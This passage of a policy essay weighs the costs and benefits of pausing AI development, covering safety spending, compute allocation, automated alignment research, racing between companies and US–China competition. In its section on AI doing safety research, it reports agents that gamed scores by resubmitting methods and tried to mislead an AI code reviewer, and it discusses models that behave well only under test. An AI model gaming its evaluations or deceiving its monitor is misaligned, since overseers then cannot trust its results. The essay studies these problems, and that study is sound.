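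Bostrom replies that a pause can come too early. If nothing visibly dangerous happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another one when it would do more good. Failed campaigns for a pause can have the same effect, since people who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come lose credibility. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The absence of significant harm is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, but their point about learning is stronger.

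A pause now may be less premature than an earlier one would have been. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic accepted that a 2023 pause might have come too early but thought this unlikely for a pause in 2026. Amodei's view that current models are a rich source of insight also supports this. If researchers can already learn a lot from existing systems, part of the windfall is available before AGI.

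Suppose a government can win support for only one year of delay, and the risk is 20 percent whether it pauses before or after AGI. If a year of safety work before AGI lowers the risk by 5 percent, an early pause removes 1 percentage point, while a pause in the first year after AGI removes about 8. Saving the year for later is then better if the late pause has more than about a one in eight chance of happening. But if current models are informative enough that a year of work on them would lower the risk by 25 percent, an early pause removes 5 points, and the late pause would need a more than 60 percent chance of happening.

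However, an early pause may not use up the political support for a later one. It could make a later pause more likely if it ended on time and left behind trained inspectors and a working agreement between rivals.

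## Making AI safer without adding time

The delays considered so far all allow more time for safety work, but people die during that time. A technique that made superintelligence safer immediately would avoid the deaths that come with waiting. It might come from more spending on safety research or from AI systems that do the research, and developers would adopt it more readily if it required little of them. Narrower AI could also cure enough disease that fewer people die during a long delay.

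### What an immediate cut in risk is worth

In the basic model from Bostrom, a risk that falls by 10 percent a year has an *r* of 0.105, so ordinary safety work halves it in

ln 2 / *r* = 0.693 / 0.105 = 6.6 years.

A technique that halved the risk today would therefore replace 6.6 years of waiting. About 410 million people would die in that time at the present rate of 62 million deaths a year. Both figures are calculated from Bostrom's formula and the death statistics, and he states neither.

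The technique would save about 230 million of the 410 million people. This assumes the model's 81 percent chance of a successful launch and, as in the earlier invented example, that superintelligence leads to cures that eventually prevent 70 percent of deaths.

The full 6.6 years also depends on the starting risk and the speed of research. The table below starts from a 50 percent risk and shows what would change if that risk were halved immediately.

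| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait without the technique | Best wait with it | Risk at launch without it | Risk at launch with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% | 25% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | None | 44% | 25% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | None | 32% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 2.8 years | 19% | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 4.2 years | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.4% | 3.4% |

When research is fast, the technique saves little time, because researchers would soon halve the risk anyway. When research is very slow, it is best to launch at once with or without the technique, so its only benefit is a safer launch. The same is true when the starting risk is low. If a 10 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, halving it saves no time but lowers the risk at launch by 5 percentage points. In a population of 8.2 billion, that saves about 410 million lives in expectation.

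The calculation assumes that research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year after the technique arrives. If the technique only brings forward a discovery that researchers would have made two years later, it saves at most two years.

The technique adds little for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and expects everyone to wait for the best date. In Binder's model it shortens the wait from 38 years to 32 and raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, because ordinary research would have removed nearly all the risk by then. But if nobody waits, halving a 50 percent risk raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points. The case for techniques that take no time is therefore strongest when a long delay is unlikely.

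### Spending more on safety

The simplest way to look for such techniques is to pay more people to do it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, through lower economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

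US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. In his full model, spending at least 1 percent a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, without counting future generations.

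*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe.) The paper finds that an ideal planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even with risk estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe. It concludes that current underinvestment in safety is "colossal".

That conclusion doesn't follow directly, because the 10 percent is what the planner would pay to eliminate the danger completely, and no laboratory can do that. Jones's 5 percent depends on how effective the spending is. Given the value he places on a life, spending 1 percent of GDP for 20 years is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is 10 percent or more, but nobody has measured whether research on that scale would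 achieve it.

Even with more money, it also takes time to train more researchers. One percent of GDP in the United States alone is about $300 billion a year, far more than the few people now trained in alignment could use well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field already has far more promising directions than people to work on them.

### Where the computing power comes from

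Computing power is easier to redirect than people are. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. If the developer changes nothing, humanity has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

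Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't delay any advance in capability. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and the developer does more of the extra safety work early, a starting risk of 75 percent falls to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Early work is better because what researchers learn makes all the later stages less dangerous.

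Gan assumes that pausing for a year at the start would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. The extra safety work therefore achieves about two-thirds of the benefit of a year's pause without adding any delay. However, Gan also uses this assumption to set how productive safety research is, so the result depends on a guess about what a pause would do. If a year's pause would reduce the risk by much less, so would the extra computing power.

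The model assumes that safety improves less than proportionally as developers devote more computing power to it. At the original safety share of 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers can learn from AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so tripling the share to 15 percent speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

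The computing power could also come from capability research, which would add only about three days for each percentage point moved. At the 11.5 percent sacrifice, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point, so taking computing power only from customer services can provide nearly all the benefit. Customers may object to slower or scarcer services, and a developer that depends on their payments may object too.

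Developers publish little about how much they devote to safety work. According to Gan, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026, but a single week doesn't show a trend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team behind that project within a year. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it didn't grow as OpenAI added computing power. If total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a fifth of today's stock is about 1 percent of the total two years later. A legal minimum would avoid this problem if it were set as a share of a developer's current computing power.

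### AI that does safety research

If there are too few human researchers, AI might do some of their work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a more detailed test. The test, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten known failures, including telling users what they want to hear, making false statements despite having the correct information, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting loopholes in a task.

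For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model on a single chip for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

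Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make shortcuts difficult. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Each score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also kept an extra benchmark secret from the agents to test whether the improvement carried over.

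For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the small model's result on that extra benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods behaved better in almost all of the automated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in two much larger models.

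For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. But the humans had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but the result does show that AI can try many ideas cheaply.

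The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they found, and none affected the reported methods. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One experiment was closer to how developers might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. This early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. However, the agents had been trying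 to raise the score on this same kind of audit, so the 65 percent may overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

Faster safety research would help a lot even without a sudden breakthrough. In Bostrom's model, doubling the speed of safety progress from the 10 percent case shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 7.5 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 percent to 10. Average remaining life rises from 910 years to about 1,050, nearly the same gain as halving the risk today. The benefit shrinks if the AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up capability research and developers launch as soon as they can.

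### Failures that nobody can score

Fixing known failures is unusually well suited to automation because a benchmark can show whether a fix has worked. A system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them is much harder to fix. Training it to pass more tests might make it safer, or might only teach it which behaviour to hide.

The August study doesn't resolve this. In the later experiments on larger models, the researchers sensibly rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. But the main experiments used small models, which are much less able to plan a deception than the systems people worry about.

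Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could mislead people even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks where experts can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, such as judging whether a test on today's model is evidence about its successor. If people train these AIs by rewarding reports that look right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

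Combining many results can also give false confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that five safety tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03 percent. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20 percent. AI researchers built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce so many studies that nobody has time to work out which ones rely on the same assumption.

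In most sciences, later experiments reveal such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment this may happen too late, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Human researchers could make the same error, but their work is usually easier for other humans to check.

Researchers might get reliable AI help with safety problems that people can't judge in two ways. They could train AI on tasks that people can judge and hope it stays reliable on harder ones, or they could break hard questions into parts that people can check. Neither method works well enough to rely on yet. So automating safety research could soon remove many ordinary faults from AI systems while barely changing the estimate of catastrophic risk. Its best immediate use may be to take over routine work, giving human researchers more time for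 problems that nobody can yet score.

### The alignment tax

Developers who face competition may refuse even a reliable safety method if they have to give up too much to use it. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of an otherwise similar unsafe one. The safe system may answer more slowly, need more computing power, perform worse or come out later.

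Chen and colleagues limited this tax in their experiment by rejecting any method that clearly lowered a trained model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Some human proposals improved safety but failed this check, which shows that the tax is a real obstacle. In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, a change that customers would notice quickly.

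A method can pass the check and still make the model less capable. The researchers rejected a method only if the range of statistical uncertainty for its score lay entirely below the original model's range. If the original model answered 60 percent of a test's 500 questions correctly, a method could lower that score by about 8 percentage points and still pass. It could also damage skills that nobody tested, such as programming or long-term planning. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would need to measure those skills too.

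Most of the agents' methods were cheap because they used the small model's own answers as training material. Safety measures for superintelligence may be more expensive, since a developer might have to slow the system down so that people can follow its work, or keep it off the internet even though it would be most useful there. These measures could prevent serious harm, but few companies would adopt them for commercial reasons alone.

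A method with a low tax may also provide little safety. A filter that blocks rude words costs almost nothing, but it has no effect on whether a system is plotting against its developers. If companies choose safety methods mainly by cost, they will tend to adopt those that fix visible, embarrassing failures, because these fixes also please customers. It would be more useful to compare methods by how much risk they remove per unit of cost, but nobody can yet measure how much a method reduces the risk of the most dangerous failures.

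### Narrower AI that makes waiting cheaper

A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that it offers a false choice between superintelligence, which could solve almost anything, and a world that hardly improves without it. AI designed for particular tasks could also bring large benefits. If it cured diseases, a longer wait for safety research would do less harm, although it wouldn't make superintelligence safer.

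Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal. A 50 percent risk that fell by 10 percent a year would by then be below 0.3 percent. If the death rate fell in the same proportion as ageing, the wait would involve five years of deaths at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, equal to 9.5 years of deaths now.

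The next table uses the basic model with the same 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress. It assumes that the death rate before launch falls immediately.

| Fall in the death rate | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 20% | 11 years | 15% | 68% |
| 50% | 15 years | 10% | 74% |
| 90% | 32 years | 1.7% | 91% |

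Even a modest improvement in medicine therefore makes it sensible to wait for a safer launch. Wider use of existing treatments would also lower the death rate, so the improvement doesn't have to come from AI.

The effect is smaller for people who want superintelligence for more than a longer life. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year and expect life after launch to be twice as good, cutting the death rate by 90 percent lengthens the best wait only from 6.7 years to 13. Bostrom notes that such people might still want to launch fairly soon even if nobody died, provided safety kept improving.

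In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He proposes a policy under which developers would build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but never combines high levels of all three. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist but does nothing else would qualify, and a general assistant that needs a person to approve each step might too.

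Aguirre would put hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, to prevent anyone from building systems with all three properties. Developers of such systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without negligence, while makers of more limited tools would have some legal protection. He leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later, once science and government are ready for them.

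He expects tools to revolutionise medicine, but the results of AI-designed drugs so far suggest a smaller effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology far more than drug development, which depends on slow or expensive experiments. The need for these experiments would also slow a superintelligence somewhat, so sticking to tools could sacrifice less medical progress than it first appears.

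Keeping tools narrow may also be difficult. A program is more useful to a medical researcher if it can read every relevant paper, plan an experiment and run it overnight, but each of those abilities makes it more general or more autonomous. The agents in the August study read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments for up to two days. Strict limits on autonomy could therefore hold back automated safety research as well as dangerous systems. Narrow tools can be dangerous too, since a program that designs drugs may also help someone design a poison.

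A government could pay for medical tools without accepting the rest of Aguirre's plan. Even if superintelligence came early, the resulting treatments would already have helped people. Few other measures are useful whether or not a delay succeeds.

### Telling a real gain from an apparent one

A safety method that works well in an experiment may do nothing for the systems that matter. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an example from April. Nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, much as humans might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

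Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which the agents had not worked on. But when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement, so the 0.97 could not be counted as a reduction in risk. The company tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a later attempt might succeed.

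A method should therefore work on several increasingly capable models before anyone shortens a delay because of it. The August methods did better at this, though success on larger models is still far from success on superintelligence. Developers also keep training a model after its first safety training, which could undo the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

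Independent checks matter too, because a company has a commercial interest in showing that its systems are safe. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered the AI researchers, reviewed their code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating, so the researchers and their reviewer may have shared blind spots. Anthropic has released the code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on open models, but they would need the company's cooperation to repeat the one on the unreleased version of Opus. The study's title now limits its claim to well-characterized failures, unlike an earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

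Finally, a safety method may speed up AI progress. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to attract enormous investment. The check in the August study would not catch this problem, because it rejected only methods that made a model less capable. Someone could also automate capability research with much the same system by replacing the safety benchmarks with programming ones.

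Such a side effect doesn't always outweigh the benefit. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and developers will launch as soon as they can. A method that halves the risk but brings the launch forward by a year lowers the overall risk to about 28 percent. A method that removes only a twentieth of the risk and also brings the launch forward by a year raises the overall risk to about 53 percent.

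## What happens when rivals do not slow down

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker who can choose a launch date and keep to it. In practice, developers and governments want different dates, and an attempt to get a better date can produce a worse one. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but gives no evidence of how likely they are. There is some evidence in the history of other technologies, though none of them is a close match for AI.

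### Work that moves elsewhere

If one country bans large training runs, developers may carry on in another country, in secret, or in a military programme that the ban exempts. Restrictions on science have had this effect before. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and three years later California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

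Frontier AI is harder to move or hide than a biology laboratory, because it needs enormous data centres and only a few companies can make the best chips. A pause would cover more of the work if governments tracked those chips and inspected the largest data centres, including military ones. Governments rarely agree to include the military. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Bostrom worries that such an exemption would push AI towards destructive uses, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

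### Computing power that piles up

An overhang is computing power or methods that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, and that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. By the paper's formula, the time from automated coding to an AI that outperforms the best human experts would shrink from 18 months to about 11 after a one-year pause, and to about six and a half after a two-year pause. The two-year pause would therefore delay that AI by only about a year.

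Whether the faster finish is more dangerous depends on when safety work is most productive. Gan assumes that researchers learn equally fast at every stage, so what they learn during the pause protects them later. Bostrom expects the safety windfall only with the most advanced systems, and an overhang would leave less time to use it. He also thinks an overhang would give people less chance to adapt to weaker AI. Nobody has paused the whole field long enough to test either view.

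Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting new data centres as well as training runs, and by lifting the limits in stages. These limits would also hold back narrower AI for medicine. Better methods are harder to stop than new data centres, since researchers can develop some of them with small experiments. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, and then nobody can control it.

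### Enforcement that grows and pauses that never end

A strict ban needs an agency to enforce it, and Bostrom fears that a powerful one could push the world towards totalitarianism. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without having that effect, but it deals with a limited number of large facilities. An AI agency could work in a similar way while dangerous training requires large data centres. If better methods made such training possible on a few ordinary chips, enforcing the same ban would take far more surveillance. A long pause gives those methods more time to appear, so it carries a greater risk of oppressive enforcement than a short one. Legislators could reduce the risk by restricting inspectors to sites above a certain size and making their powers expire unless renewed.

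A temporary pause can also become permanent. Bostrom compares leaders who keep thinking "not today" to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force, although Norway objected to it and Japan left the commission in 2019. It has lasted partly because many member countries came to oppose commercial whaling altogether, though, and not only because they kept putting off a decision to resume.

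Other pauses have ended. In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed most of them after agreeing on safety guidelines in 1975. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and lifted the restriction in 2017 once it had a process for reviewing them. In both cases people had a specific task to finish, which gave them a reason to end the pause. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement in AI. The danger of endless postponement is greater if a single developer dominates or an international body controls the timing.

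### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter that is the best test so far of whether a false alarm discredits later warnings. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

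No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too little. Other critics thought the letter distracted people from harms that AI was already causing.

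The letter warned of serious risks without predicting a disaster within six months, but it was still easy to dismiss when none happened. Even so, it doesn't seem to have discredited the case for slowing down. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to pace the development of automated AI research, and in September Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported a slowdown. This is only one case, and new incidents involving AI systems probably did more than the old warnings to change people's minds. Campaigners can lower the risk to their credibility by naming the abilities or failures that should trigger a pause, so that a year without a disaster doesn't count against them.

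A failed campaign can also do some good. Bostrom notes that governments and companies may fund more safety research as an alternative to pausing.

### Who does the pausing

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and finds it most attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new agency, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But Bostrom thinks the current lead is a few months at most and that it isn't clear who holds it.

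A government moratorium can last longer and cover every company in the country, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military exemptions and abuse of power. Bostrom expects a moratorium designed by officials to solve a particular problem to be easier to end than one that follows a mass movement against AI. A government could instead permit development only when it meets a safety standard. That would be better in theory, but officials may be unable to write a precise enough standard, and companies may fill in forms that do nothing to reduce the danger.

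An international agreement can stop work from moving abroad and, if it covers the military, from moving there too. It is also the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, since tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more promise in a modest version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

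### Why companies race

Gan's model helps show how much a company can achieve by slowing down when its rivals do not. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for making AI more capable. Each puts another 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for leading the market, worth three times as much as each business. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three were level.

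Suppose a company considers finishing a month later. Let *V* be the fall in the total danger if all three companies take the extra month. (Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) If only one company waits, the danger falls by *V*/3. The month costs that company 0.25 percent of its value because its profits arrive later, and about 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if

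*V*/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%,

which means that *V* has to be above about 8.3 percent. By waiting, the company also protects its two rivals, but it ignores their share of the benefit and so counts only a third of the total.

Gan defines the common rule as the one that maximises the three companies' combined value. Under this rule, all three wait together, so none falls behind. Waiting is worthwhile whenever *V* is above 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower. The rule leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so even companies that cared only about their joint profits would want to go much more slowly than they do in a race.

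| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

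Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control before the final system is complete. If the common rule also made each company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent.

If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less. When one company alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds everyone. By Gan's formula, the rivals would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. A pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

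The common rule still takes 69 months, more than four years longer than the race. About 260 million people would die in those extra years at the present rate, though superintelligence could not have saved all of them. On Gan's figures, the delay is still worthwhile for someone who counts only people alive today. Assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone, the average person's chance of living to see the final system and surviving it is 25 percent in the race and about 91 percent under the rule.

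### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its main inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumes the size of the prize and the racing companies' 50 percent research share. At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would increase nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. If chip production could not keep up, the same research share would lead to a much longer delay.

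The prize seems to matter more than the companies' disregard for each other's losses. Making the prize independent of speed first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If companies first start counting all the danger they add, the prize accounts for only 39 percent. Its average share across the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, that average falls to 44 percent, and the disregard for others' losses matters more than the prize.

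Gan also sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes companies choose the assumed 50 percent. Any speed that the other two motives don't explain is therefore counted as an effect of the prize. Real companies may also hurry because they believe they are more careful than their rivals or because they fear China. If the risk is only 5 to 10 percent, the range of medians in surveys of AI researchers, the companies in the model would race even without a prize.

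The common rule also looks good in the lower-risk case, where it cuts the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent and takes about 48 months by Gan's formula. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of months.

### When companies can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose their pace once and cannot react to one another, which may make cooperation look harder than it is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. A safety level rises steadily as research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below that level, but if either exceeds it, a disaster can end the profits of both.

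Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let *g* be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the companies' full speed. In the simplest version, the danger above the safety level is a constant λ per year. The companies can keep to a safe pace without government help if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

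and racing stops being a stable outcome if

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and *g* is one half. The companies then race if the danger is below 5 percent a year and pace themselves if it is above 10 percent. Between those figures they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. A public promise could therefore help by changing those expectations, although it would fail in Gan's model. But both thresholds rise with the profits at stake, so companies whose profits grow very fast would slow down voluntarily only if they thought the danger was very high.

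Cooperation is harder when a company can develop new models in secret, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent, a danger of 7 percent a year keeps both companies to a safe pace even if cheating stays hidden for more than four years. If the danger is 5.2 percent a year, cooperation fails if cheating can stay hidden for five months.

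Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and OpenAI has said it will do the same, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Such access would deter cheating on a slowdown only if rivals learned quickly when a company sped up.

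### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

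Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, since a company that speeds up still gains as much as before. The accord could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but companies may use part of the improvement to go faster. In the model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes them spend all their remaining computing power on capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan probably overstates this effect, because real companies need some computing power to serve their customers. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it may do little to expose hidden progress.

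*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, by Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), discusses the main requirements for an agreement to slow down. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, such as a limit on abilities or on computing power for research. Somebody would have to check that they kept to it, and the methods for this are still at an early stage. The government would have to support the agreement, remove legal barriers to coordination and make the rules binding. The accord's auditors could help with the checking, but the companies have not agreed on a pace.

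Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as with no agreement. By Gan's less bleak figures, the risk would be about 40 percent instead of 75 if two companies kept to the common rule and the third continued at its old pace. Gan assumes that each company adds a third of the danger. Leicht's view is more accurate if most of the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful.

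### The American lead over China

US officials' main objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Trump said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei partly shares this concern. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants slower development but also wants democratic countries to stay ahead.

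The US lead over China may be small. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in showing that China has nearly caught up, but it also quotes JPMorgan's view that Chinese models released over the summer came close to the US frontier. A gap in test scores doesn't show how many months behind China is, which determines how long the United States could pause and stay ahead.

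In September, China's government rejected the calls for a slowdown. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Chinese commentators in Global Times described the calls as an attempt to contain China. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's essay also asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China. Singer thinks the government's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

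Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the two countries as well as to companies. In their model, when one side is ahead, safe pacing begins with the leader holding back until the other catches up, and then both advance together. The leader accepts this because a disaster would destroy its own profits too. If the model does apply to countries, a US government that insists on keeping its lead rules out this route to cooperation.

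Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder steps would be to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and then to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

If China does not take part, American companies can at most agree on a common rule and use up the national lead together. This would give them more time than a single company has, because they would no longer have to worry about one another. With a one-year lead, a 12-month delay under Gan's common rule would cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent, not counting any danger from Chinese developers. Cutting it to 5.8 percent would take another 39 months, and the United States is very unlikely to have that large a lead.

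## Writing rules for a limited delay

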